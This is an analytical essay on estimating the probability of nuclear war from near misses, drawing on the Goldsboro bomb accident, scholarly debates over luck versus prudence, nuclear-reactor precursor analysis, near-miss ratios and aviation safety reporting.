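Barrier analysis comes from engineering, and it fits machines better than leaders. Hellman points out that a cooling pump in a nuclear power plant is either working or broken, while crises that could lead to nuclear war vary by degree. A president's caution might hold 99% of the time on a quiet day and much less often after two weeks of confrontation. An analyst can allow for this by estimating c separately for calm and tense periods, but the estimates for tense periods will rest on very few cases.

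### The Goldsboro bomb

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart in flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons. The accident is one of the best tests of barrier analysis because engineers examined the barriers afterward.

In *The final switch*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) quotes a 1987 review by Sandia National Laboratories that explains how the first bomb came to be armed. The bomb had a manual arming pin that had to slide out horizontally, and the crew could pull it from the cockpit with a lanyard. As the plane twisted apart, the distortion of the weapons bay pulled out the pin. This armed a generator, which started to power the bomb as it fell free. Pressure switches, the parachute, a timer and the batteries then operated, and when the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.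 The bomb did not explode because a ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to safe.

The best-known document about the accident is a 1969 memo by Parker F. Jones, the head of Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department. Jones found errors in a popular account of the crash he was checking, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the bomb had come very close to exploding. Three of its four safety devices had failed, and "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* also reports his judgment that an electrical jolt could easily have shorted that switch.

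The 1987 review describes the three failures in "three of four failed" as one piece of bad luck rather than three separate ones. Once the generator was armed and the bomb was falling, it says, the remaining steps followed as a natural consequence. Several of the devices existed to distinguish a dropped bomb from one still in its rack, so they would not have stopped an accident in which the bomb was dropped. The bomb therefore had only two barriers against one, the pin and the ready-safe switch.

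Before the crash, officials had based their risk estimates on the number of barriers. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor," citing the four separate control mechanisms needed to set off a bomb. In August of that year, less than two and a half years before the crash, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero," according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Four independent mechanisms that each failed once in 100 times would fail together once in 100 million.

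### How likely was the last switch to fail?

Wellerstein cites an internal Sandia film in which engineers say that other ready-safe switches had operated inadvertently in about 30 incidents. The film doesn't give the number of occasions on which a switch could have failed, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it. The rate would be 10% if there were 300 such occasions and 0.1% if there were 30,000. Neither rate would apply directly to a switch in an aircraft that was breaking apart.

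The second Goldsboro bomb is more informative, since it went through the same breakup. A Sandia analysis from February 1961, which the National Security Archive published in 2014, found that hitting the ground had turned its switch to the armed position. The impact had also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to explode. The parachute had not opened, so the high-voltage battery had never started. The second bomb was therefore not close to a nuclear explosion, but it showed that a crash could move the kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from exploding.

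One of the two switches turned, but two cases are far too few for a precise estimate. The first bomb also landed by parachute, so its switch took a gentler blow. An estimate for c between about 1% and 30% seems defensible, counting from when the firing signal was sent. The low end applies if only a hard impact would turn the switch, and the high end allows for the electrical short that Jones worried about.

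Even a 1% chance is far above what safety officials wanted. In the late 1960s, they set a limit of one accidental explosion per million years for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. If the switch had a 10% chance of failing at Goldsboro, that one night carried as much risk as the limit allowed over 100,000 years. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts concluded that they could not even show analytically how unsafe a weapon was in accidents such as crashes and fires.

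### What remains in dispute

Nobody seriously disputes what physically happened to the first bomb, but people describe it in opposite ways. An engineer in the Sandia film says that some would say the bomb "worked exactly like designed," while others would say that every switch but one had operated. The National Security Archive writes that the arming switch did exactly what it was supposed to do, yet calls the accident alarming. Both descriptions are correct, since the reassuring one is about what the switch did that night and the alarming one is about how often it would do the same.

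Accounts conflict on whether the second bomb's conventional explosives detonated. According to the 1987 review, they detonated on impact. The 1961 analysis describes the position of the bomb's switch and the damage to the contacts, which would be surprising if the explosives had gone off around them. The 1961 analysis is probably right, because its writers examined parts from the crash within weeks.

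How close Goldsboro came to catastrophe also depends on which catastrophe is meant. An accidental explosion would have killed a great many people, but it would not necessarily have started a war. A 1959 Sandia study had warned that an accident might look like the start of a surprise attack, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discussed a similar danger in January 1963. But when a reader asked about this, Wellerstein replied that a single bomb in North Carolina, with no sign of an approaching bomber, would make an odd first strike. Another reader answered that perceptions could matter more than facts when leaders had little time.

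If the accident had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, and an explosion had a 2% chance of leading to war, the accident's closeness to war is 0.2%. The accident is frightening evidence about weapons safety, but it should add little to an estimate of the risk of nuclear war between great powers.

### Old news in a new document

Eric Schlosser obtained Jones's memo while researching his book, and *The Guardian* published it in September 2013. KVPR (2013), a public radio station, reported on the newly declassified document and its blunt assessment, but also told listeners that the Goldsboro story was well known. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms-control analyst, found "nothing new" in the coverage and explained that declassified documents attract the press (*Ghosts in the Machine*, Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

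Krepon was largely right. Jones was commenting on an account that was already public in 1969, and the National Security Archive had also posted notes of the 1963 meeting, in which McNamara said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. The memo did not reveal another accident, but it made the account of the last switch more credible by showing that a senior safety engineer had reviewed the popular story and accepted its central claim.

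An analyst who collects near misses from news reports could easily count Goldsboro twice, once from an old list and once as a 2013 discovery. Wellerstein also noticed people online confusing the Goldsboro bombs with one that a different aircraft had lost near Savannah, Georgia, in 1958. An analyst who made that mistake would count two events as one.

Counting the same evidence twice is harder to notice. McNamara's remark, Jones's memo, the 1987 review and the Sandia film all support the claim that the bomb barely failed to explode. If the four were independent, and each was five times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, their combined likelihood ratio would be 5⁴, or 625. But all four probably rely on the 1961 examination of the wreckage, so any error in it would affect them all. Their combined ratio could be little more than 5.

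In the same remark, McNamara mentioned a crash in Texas, which puzzled a researcher who knew of no public record of such a close call there. Schlosser identifies it as the loss of a B-47 bomber carrying a Mark 39 bomb near Abilene. The bomb's conventional explosives detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. If both crashes involved the same kind of bomb, Goldsboro was not a freak event, and the Texas crash needs its own estimate of c.

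### Luck or prudence

The last barrier at Goldsboro was a switch, and engineers could in principle have tested a thousand like it. Analysts disagree much more about how reliable people are, and a person was the last barrier in most of the famous near misses.

The 2014 Chatham House report by Lewis and colleagues is the best-known statement of the pessimistic view. They left out weapons accidents like Goldsboro and chose 13 cases in which, in their judgment, misperception or error nearly led to nuclear use. They conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance." In their account of the 1979 exercise tape, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, waited one minute before telling President Carter that a Soviet attack had been confirmed, a delay that may have been crucial.

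The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were responsible and careful, and the incidents were not very close to nuclear use. In his 2015 article, he calls the claim that we have been lucky "either metaphorical or unverifiable." He accepts that leaders considered nuclear weapons in many crises, planned for their use and raised alert levels, but he distinguishes this from being on the verge of ordering a strike. He thinks the Soviet Union came that close in the Cuban missile crisis, and that Israel perhaps did, to some extent, in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. He adds that false alarms never led an American president to contemplate a nuclear strike.

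These conclusions conflict less than their tone suggests, partly because they draw on very different lists. Lewis and colleagues looked for cases that came close, while Tertrais included many that other people had only called close. A longer list will usually have a lower average c, but a low average does not make the total risk low. Suppose that 47 of Tertrais's 49 episodes had a 0.1% chance of ending in nuclear use and his two exceptions had a 20% chance each. The average would be only 0.9%, and the two exceptions would account for about 90% of the total risk. That record could be described as either "safe with rare exceptions" or "dangerously lucky".

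Tertrais has a good point about verification, but it also applies to his own view. We would expect no nuclear use if leaders were prudent, but luck would also produce that record fairly often. If each of the 13 Chatham House cases had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all of them would be 88%. With a 10% chance each, it would be 25%. The record is about 3.5 times as likely under the lower figure, which favors Tertrais but does not rule out the higher one.

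Tertrais is less convincing when he writes that there has been no publicly known "serious weapon accident." The Defense Department's own list has 32 weapon accidents, and Goldsboro is hard to describe as anything but serious. He also mocks the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow for calling a nuclear explosion within a decade a mathematical certainty. But Snow's warning, as Tertrais reports it, assumed that a dozen more countries would build nuclear weapons, which never happened.

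His more serious objection is to the whole method. He argues that deterrence rests on human reasoning, so it would be wrong to calculate its risks as engineers do for complex machines. Unlike a switch, a frightened officer might try harder when the stakes rise. This is a reason to assume that human barriers are more likely to hold in the cases that matter most, but not that they are almost certain to hold, because fear can also make people misread a situation. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, include self-control, along with accidents, among the sources of risk in a nuclear crisis.

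Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author of the Chatham House report, has developed its argument about luck furthest. *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger, and that scholars should study luck instead of assuming that leaders managed each crisis. As evidence, it compares how people in France and other countries have interpreted the Cuban missile crisis. Pelopidas's warning is useful because a success looks the same whether control or luck produced it. But "luck" does not give the analyst a value for c, because survivors could call themselves lucky whether the chance of disaster had been 5% or 50%.

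### Can a person be a reliable barrier?

The two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret a person's refusal to act. Lewis and colleagues attribute it to luck in who was on duty, and ask how long such judgments can keep favoring caution. Tertrais sees it as what careful people in well-designed systems normally do.

The analyst can treat this as a question about the duty roster. Suppose ten officers share a post, and eight of them would refuse to pass on a doubtful alarm. The barrier then fails 20% of the time, however admirable the officer on duty was. If nine of the ten would have passed it on, the barrier fails 90% of the time, and the world was lucky that the officer on duty did not. An account of one officer's heroism is not enough to estimate c, because c depends on what the other nine would have done.

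There is very little evidence about the other nine. The closest thing to a test is the mistaken Soviet alert order that Podvig describes, which only one of about thirty command centers obeyed. That would be a failure rate of about 3%, which supports Tertrais. But obeying an alert order is a much smaller step than launching a missile. The crews also had the same training and distrust of their equipment, so their decisions were not independent, and whatever persuaded one crew might have persuaded most of them.

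It also matters whether the person was following the rules. If an officer's job is to judge whether an alarm is genuine, the system is working as planned when he identifies a false one. If the rules required him to pass the alarm on, his refusal was a system failure with a lucky result, and the authorities might prevent another refusal by retraining the crews or automating the step. Disobedience is also not always cautious. Lewis and colleagues describe US missile officers in 2013 who broke safety rules by sleeping on duty with the blast door open.

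Evidence about leaders is just as mixed. The naval scholar Andrew Stigler doubts Kennedy's high estimate of the odds of war in 1962, but in *The Danger of False Peril* (2016) he finds it sobering that a president would start a confrontation while believing the odds were so high. That decision is hard to reconcile with extraordinary prudence, even if Kennedy was careful once the crisis had begun. Past restraint may also be a poor guide to how newer nuclear powers will behave. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* notes that many of their leaders run personalistic regimes, where institutions and public opinion do less to check a leader's biases.

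Analysts also disagree about how seriously to take Russia's supposed nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. Tertrais, quoted by SpaceWar, said that Russia would have made unusual moves or held unusual exercises if it had really wanted to frighten the West, and that it had done neither. Perkovich (2026) agrees that most of the threats did not deserve to be taken seriously. But he reports that public and secretly collected evidence from late September and early October 2022 indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. If that evidence holds up, the Russian leadership was at least considering a step that Tertrais saw no sign of. Outsiders may have to wait decades for the files that would show how seriously it considered that step.

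Chatham House (2022) acknowledges that analysts still disagree about what counts as a near miss and whether some of the famous cases were close at all. More documents will settle some of these disputes, but not all, because people who agree on the facts can still judge closeness differently.

### How people judge what almost happened

Experts tend to accept the near misses that suit their theories. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported two studies of professional observers of world politics. In the first, they tended to reject the idea that history might have turned out differently at particular moments when it would have undermined their preferred explanation of the past. In the second, many experts whose forecasts had failed argued that the outcome they had predicted had nearly happened. Both tendencies were stronger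 among experts who disliked ambiguity and preferred simple explanations.

We should therefore expect a believer in nuclear deterrence and a campaigner for disarmament to disagree about 1983 even if they have read the same files. An estimate deserves more attention when it goes against its author's theory. Tertrais's exception for the Cuban missile crisis is significant, for example, because he defends deterrence.

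Listing possibilities in detail can instead make the same experts overestimate the chance of other outcomes. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow described five studies in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). When they asked experts to break down the ways history could have gone differently into increasingly specific scenarios, the experts gave those alternatives more total probability, and their estimates could add up to more than 100%. Barrier analysis is prone to this error. Someone who gives a 10% chance to nuclear war in 1962 might give 5% each to six separate routes, such as a submarine attack or an invasion of Cuba, and arrive at 30% without learning anything new. It helps to estimate the chance of peace as well, and to make all the figures add up to 100%.

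People also mistake nearness for probability. In five studies reported in *When the Unreal Is More Likely than the Real* (1998), the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen asked people to judge, after the fact, how likely different outcomes had been. When the margin was narrow, they sometimes rated the result that had not happened as more likely than the one that had. For example, they could say that a team that narrowly lost had been more likely to win. A narrow margin is some evidence that the other result was likely, but it doesn't always justify concluding that it was the more likely one.

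Phrases like "one switch away" and "minutes from launch" can mislead readers about how close an incident came to catastrophe. Suppose one incident stopped at its last barrier, which fails once in 1,000 times, and another stopped with three barriers left, each of which fails 20% of the time even after the others have failed. The first had a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe and the second had a 0.8% chance, so the second was eight times as likely to end in catastrophe even though the first sounds closer.

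The risk researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found an error in the other direction. In experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants evaluated the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions under time pressure. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favorably than the one whose mission failed. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

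Some reassurance is reasonable when a barrier holds. Suppose an engineer thinks a switch is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 50%, which gives an average of 25.5%. After seeing the switch hold once, the engineer should lower that average to about 17%. Treating the near miss as a plain success ignores the large risk that remains.

Teigen's participants thought too much about the outcome that nearly happened, while Dillon and Tinsley's thought too little about it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), the research with Matthew Cronin that Schneier quoted, helps to explain the difference. It covered decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People tended to take precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that had almost happened, but not if they saw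 it only as a disaster that had not occurred. The same incident can therefore make an audience complacent or afraid, depending on how the witness describes it.

Officials responsible for nuclear weapons have reasoned like the complacent group. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts reported that they could not say how unsafe the weapons were in an accident. One possible conclusion was that the whole stockpile needed replacing. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials instead decided that more studies and gradual improvements would be acceptable, because no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred.

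## Near misses in industries where accidents also happen

Power plants, factories and airlines have both near misses and accidents, so analysts there can compare their estimates with what happened, which nobody can do by counting nuclear wars. The nuclear power industry has one of the most developed methods, precursor analysis, which estimates the probability of an accident by scoring how close each recorded incident came to one and adding up the scores.

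### From an incident report to a yearly risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The program studies precursors to severe damage to a reactor's core, which holds the fuel. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) was the first large study and covered US plants from 1969 to 1979.

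The work starts with incident reports. US law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and inspectors stationed at each plant would notice a missing report. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute." Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. In each, a safety function had failed, more than one had degraded, or something unusual had happened, such as the plant losing its outside electricity supply.

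They also tested their screening by reviewing a random 10% of the reports again. Minarick concluded that they had probably found about 83% of the precursors in the database, which implies that the database contained about 204. Nobody can make that correction for nuclear weapons incidents, because there is no full set of reports to sample.

The analyst next places each incident on an event tree. This diagram starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. Some paths end in core damage.

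The analysts estimated the probability of each branch from the reports where they could. For example, they found eight failures of the backup system that supplies water to remove heat from the reactor. They counted a failure as 1 if operators could not have fixed it within 20 to 30 minutes, as 0.5 if they could have fixed it at the equipment itself, and usually as 0.1 if they could have fixed it from the control room. The eight failures added up to 6.1. Plants did not report successes, so the analysts had to estimate how often the system had been tested or needed. Their estimate of about 5,600 times gives a failure rate of 0.11%.

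Minarick walked the regulators through one case in the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982). At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, the emergency diesel generators were unavailable for 7.5 hours. Nothing else went wrong, but core damage could have followed if four more things had happened:

- Outside power failed during those hours. Plants lost it about 0.041 times a year, so the chance was 0.041 × 7.5/8,760, or 0.0035%.
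- The plant's own turbine failed to keep the plant supplied (75%).
- Operators could not get the diesels running in time (50%).
- The one part of the backup water system that could run without electric power also failed (10%).

Multiplying these four probabilities gives about 1.3 in a million, and the other paths through the tree add almost nothing. Only the first came from counting events, and the other three were engineering judgments, even in an industry with thousands of incident reports.

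The last step is to add up these probabilities and divide by the study's 432 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The sum includes only incidents that began with a real disturbance. It leaves out Calvert Cliffs because the plant never lost outside power during those hours, and the study counts real losses of power separately. The result is the near-miss rate multiplied by average closeness, λ × c.

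### The 1982 estimate and the industry's reply

Minarick and Kukielka estimated the risk of severe core damage at between 0.17% and 0.45% per reactor-year. Three events accounted for most of that estimate. One was the accident at Three Mile Island. Another was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which a worker started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged the cables of many safety systems. In the third, at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, someone dropped a light bulb into a control panel and cut off power to many of the instruments.

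The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had put the risk of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The 1982 range was 34 to 90 times higher. Part of the gap came from definitions, because a core can suffer severe damage without melting. One utility, Duke Power, put that difference at roughly a factor of ten. The two studies mostly agreed to within a factor of ten on how often individual systems failed. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, Minogue (1983), then the NRC's head of research, attributed much of the disagreement to failures with a common cause and to subtle interactions that the models could not represent. Multiplying the failure probabilities of barriers as if they were independent leaves out the same effects.

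The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reviewed the study in September 1982 and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. INPO argued that the event trees left out useful equipment, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising. The table shows how each side arrived at its total, using figures from Minogue's memo.

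| Contribution to the sum | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Other significant incidents with a real disturbance | about 0.17 | about 0.02 |
| Total | about 1.8 | about 0.3 |
| Total divided by 432 reactor-years | 0.42% | 0.07% |

Both sides then added an allowance for losses of the main water supply, which plants did not have to report, bringing the totals to 0.45% and 0.076%. These differ by a factor of about six. Minogue thought INPO had reached its factor of 30 by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of all the other significant precursors, including faults that plants had only found during tests.

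About 85% of the remaining gap comes from the three named events. INPO counted Three Mile Island as 0.27 instead of 1 by spreading it over about 1,500 reactor-years of operation, including reactors abroad. It did not look for precursors in the added years, so the estimate was bound to fall. An analyst would make the same mistake by dividing American and Soviet near misses by a total number of years that included every other nuclear-armed country.

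Two teams of specialists differed by a factor of more than 100 in their estimates of how close the Browns Ferry fire came to damaging the core, and by a factor of almost 700 for Rancho Seco. Engineers can inspect these machines and still disagree this much, so a single confident value of c for a political crisis deserves little trust.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island had a precedent. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realized what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The reactor, which had first started up 43 days earlier, had been running at only 9% power, and its core was undamaged.

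On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. This time the reactor had been near full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve. About half of the core melted. After Davis-Besse, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had written memos warning that operators might shut off the cooling too early, but the company had not passed the warning on to the plants.

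There had also been a warning at Three Mile Island itself. Minogue's list of the 52 most significant precursors includes a relief valve that stuck there on March 29, 1978, one day after the reactor first started up and almost exactly a year before the accident.

Davis-Besse is near the bottom of that list, with a closeness of about 1 in 800. The accident at Three Mile Island does not prove that figure wrong, because unlikely things happen. But there is reason to think it was too low as a warning about reactors at full power, because event trees represent equipment that fails to start much better than they represent people who switch off working equipment. Minogue acknowledged this weakness in discussing the accident. The operators at Davis-Besse had mistakenly switched off working equipment, and their account of what they had believed, and why, was probably more useful than the fact that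 a valve had stuck.

INPO wanted more credit for operators who improvise. That is fair in many cases, but the operators at Three Mile Island ruined the reactor by intervening after a valve stuck.

### Double counting, repairs and averages

Precursor sums tend to count the same danger twice. Suppose 100 false alarms each have to get past two barriers to cause a catastrophe, and each barrier fails one time in ten. The expected number of catastrophes is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1. The first barrier fails in about ten of the alarms, and the analyst gives each of those a closeness of 10%, which adds up to 1. The first barrier holds in the other 90, but the analyst gives each of those a closeness of 1% because both barriers might have failed. That adds another 0.9, so the total is 1.9, almost twice what it should be.

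Minarick and Kukielka knew about this problem and thought it might have inflated their result about threefold, which is why their range starts at 0.17%. Some NRC staff thought the inflation was larger. The NRC's independent advisory committee decided that no proposed correction was clearly right.

Repairs cause a different bias. Plants and regulators fix what went wrong, so a sum of past incidents overstates future risk. In *Board Notification*, Purple (1982) told the NRC's licensing boards that changes the agency had required after Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and two other incidents should remove about 85% of the estimated risk. That would leave a risk of 0.026% to 0.068% per reactor-year.

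It is better to give less weight to incidents whose causes have since been fixed than to delete them all, because the estimate needs some allowance for faults nobody has found. Before 1975, few analysts would have listed a candle as a threat to a reactor, and a light bulb would have seemed no more likely. If three surprises supplied most of the risk in one decade, the next decade may have its own, and analysts who leave out all the old ones are assuming that it won't.

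An industry's average risk can also differ greatly from the risk at nearly every plant. If 10 reactors each have a 1% yearly risk and 90 each have a 0.01% risk, the average is about 0.11%, which is roughly a ninth of the risk at the first group and 11 times the risk at the second.

### What the later record suggests

US commercial reactors have had no severe core damage since 1979. Around 100 reactors were operating for most of that time, for a total of roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If the yearly risk per reactor had stayed at 0.17%, the low end of the 1982 estimate, the chance of no severe core damage over that period would be about 1 in 2,000. The estimate therefore does not describe these later years.

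The estimate may still have been right about its own period, which is all that Minarick and Kukielka claimed. One accident in 432 reactor-years is a rate of 0.23% per reactor-year, well within their range. That agreement is partly circular, since Three Mile Island supplied about half of the upper estimate. A fairer test is to leave out the accident and see how well the other incidents would have predicted it. They add up to about 0.95 expected accidents over the 432 reactor-years, or about a third of an accident after dividing by three for double counting. These totals imply a 28% to 61% chance of at least one accident. INPO's figures, treated the same way but without the correction, give about 6%.

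The accident at Three Mile Island was therefore about five to ten times as probable under the study's figures as under INPO's. This is moderately good evidence for the study, although both teams assigned their figures after the accident, which may have changed how they judged the earlier incidents.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the follow-up study covering 1980 and 1981, found about as many precursors per reactor-year as before, but they were less serious. It cautioned that not all of the apparent improvements were statistically significant. In the terms used for nuclear war, λ stayed about the same while c fell. Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 0.016% per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of 4,500 reactor-years without an accident is about 49%, so the later record is consistent with the estimate, but it is also consistent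 with a much lower risk.

Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. A lasting fault now counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. Plants filed 165 incident reports in 2024, and the NRC identified ten precursors that year. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk, so a simple count is a poor measure of the danger.

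Even here, long-term comparisons are risky. Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the annual reports because the selection rules and models have changed so much. But outsiders at least see the evidence quickly. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June 2026, less than six months after the end of the year it covers.

### Fixed ratios of near misses to accidents

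Some safety managers use a much simpler method: they assume a fixed number of near misses for every accident, so they can count one to estimate the other. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and proposed in 1931 that every major injury at work came with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

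Later critics could not check Heinrich's figures because his original records were unavailable. They also objected that minor and catastrophic accidents often have different causes. For example, BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005.

In process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and chemical releases, a commonly quoted figure is 50 to 100 near misses for every accident. *Gains from Getting Near Misses Reported*, a paper from a process-safety consultancy, adds that perhaps 100 errors or unsafe conditions lie behind each near miss. Other surveys give ratios of 300, 600 or 3,000 to 1.

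The nuclear power data show how much depends on the definition. There was one severe core damage accident between 1969 and 1979, and the number of near misses that went with it depends on what the analyst counts:

| What counts as a near miss | Near misses per accident |
|---|---|
| The most significant precursors | 51 |
| All precursors | 168 |
| Incidents that deserved a detailed review | 528 |
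| All reported incidents | about 19,400 |

All four ratios describe the same reactors over the same 11 years. The ratio also changes as safety improves. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors and no accident, so that decade has no finite ratio.

### Does 100 to 1 work for nuclear war?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, applied this kind of ratio to nuclear war in the essay *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*. He uses a ratio of 100 to 1, near the low end of the published range, and estimates that about one near miss a year now could have led to a global catastrophe. This implies a risk of around 1% a year, and he concludes that a catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

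Turchin also suggests that we live in an improbable world if there were many more near misses than we know of, but this follows only under strong assumptions. He counts several dozen near misses during the Cold War. If there were 40, each with a 1% chance of ending in war, the chance of escaping all of them would be 67%. In a reply to a reader, he guesses that we know of only one in ten. With 400 near misses, the chance falls to 2%, but only if the hidden ones were as dangerous as the known ones, which is unlikely.

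Turchin defends the low ratio by arguing that the most dangerous kind of near miss will dominate the total risk. That is true if some kinds of global near miss turn into catastrophes once in 100 times, but it is no reason to think that nuclear alarms are among them. One reader calculated the expected number of catastrophes per century, assuming that 63 years of each century pass in a cold war. A near miss every year with a ratio of 100 to 1 gives 0.63, while a near miss every ten years with a ratio of 3,000 to 1 gives 0.0021, which is 300 times lower. Turchin cites both ratios.

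The more serious problem is that the ratio of 100 to 1 is a value of c (about 1%) borrowed from another system. It could be too low for nuclear war, because a chemical plant's near misses include many routine slips, while the public list of nuclear near misses consists mostly of famous ones. But 1% could also be too high, since more human decisions may stand between a nuclear alarm and a war than between a leaking pipe and an accident. Turchin's list is also uneven, since it includes the doubtful Okinawa launch order, and his yearly rate counts epidemics and passing asteroids.

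A borrowed ratio would be more defensible if the industrial and nuclear near misses had stopped at comparable points. An analyst could sort industrial incidents by how many independent barriers were left and check whether each group had a similar accident rate across industries. If it did, the rate for incidents with one barrier left might help estimate the risk from a nuclear alarm with one barrier left. Alternatively, an analyst could count how many warnings reach each stage of review within the nuclear forces and would then have to guess only about the final steps. Until someone does this work, the published ratios support little more than a broad starting range for c, from about 0.03% to 2%.

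### Prompt and protected reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but, as with Davis-Besse, word of the near miss did not reach others who could have used it, in this case TWA's pilots.

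The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, by Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, includes it among the long-running precursor programs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report incidents, including their own mistakes, and NASA has no power to punish them. Its analysts can call a reporter to ask questions before they remove names and other identifying details and add the report to a public database.

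Reporters also get limited immunity. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their license, although it can still find that they broke the rule. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone who has committed another violation in the previous five years.

A report written within ten days avoids much of the forgetting that the Challenger students showed after two and a half years. The witness also writes it before reading other people's accounts, telling the story many times or having a reason to write a book. The system also collects incidents too dull for a book, such as a confusing chart or a misheard altitude, that may show what could cause the next crash.

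Protected reports have weaknesses that memoirs do not. Once NASA has removed the names, historians cannot question the witness or find the rest of the crew. Reporting is also voluntary, so the number of reports does not measure how often near misses happen. A rise might mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots fear punishment and want the immunity.

Nuclear forces would need a version of this reporting system that can handle secret information, with reports going to an office outside the chain of command. The office could seal the names for some decades instead of deleting them. If the missile crews on Okinawa had had such an office in 1962, historians could now look for a report from that November. Finding none from eight crews would be much stronger evidence that no launch order was sent than their silence is today.

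## From near misses to a yearly probability of nuclear war

Reactor analysts had about 19,400 incident reports and one accident to check their estimates against, while analysts of nuclear war have a few dozen known near misses and no accidental nuclear war. They can still divide the number of incidents by the number of years to get a rough near-miss rate, λ. Closeness, c, is harder to determine, and the best-known estimates base it on very different sources, including participants' memories, the fact that no war followed, and the author's own judgment.

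### Crises that could have led to war

In 2008, Hellman published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He explains it in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for a course he taught in 2012. To keep the problem manageable, he considered only crises over Cuba and multiplied four probabilities:

- An event occurs that could set off such a crisis. Hellman found three in 50 years, or 6% a year: the US missiles sent to Turkey in 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the US plan for missile defenses in eastern Europe.
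- The event leads to a crisis. One of the three did, so he used one in three.
- Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis (10% to 50%).
- That first use leads to full-scale war (10% to 50%).

The product of λ and c is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. If each crisis counts as one near miss, λ is 2% a year and c is between 1% and 25%.

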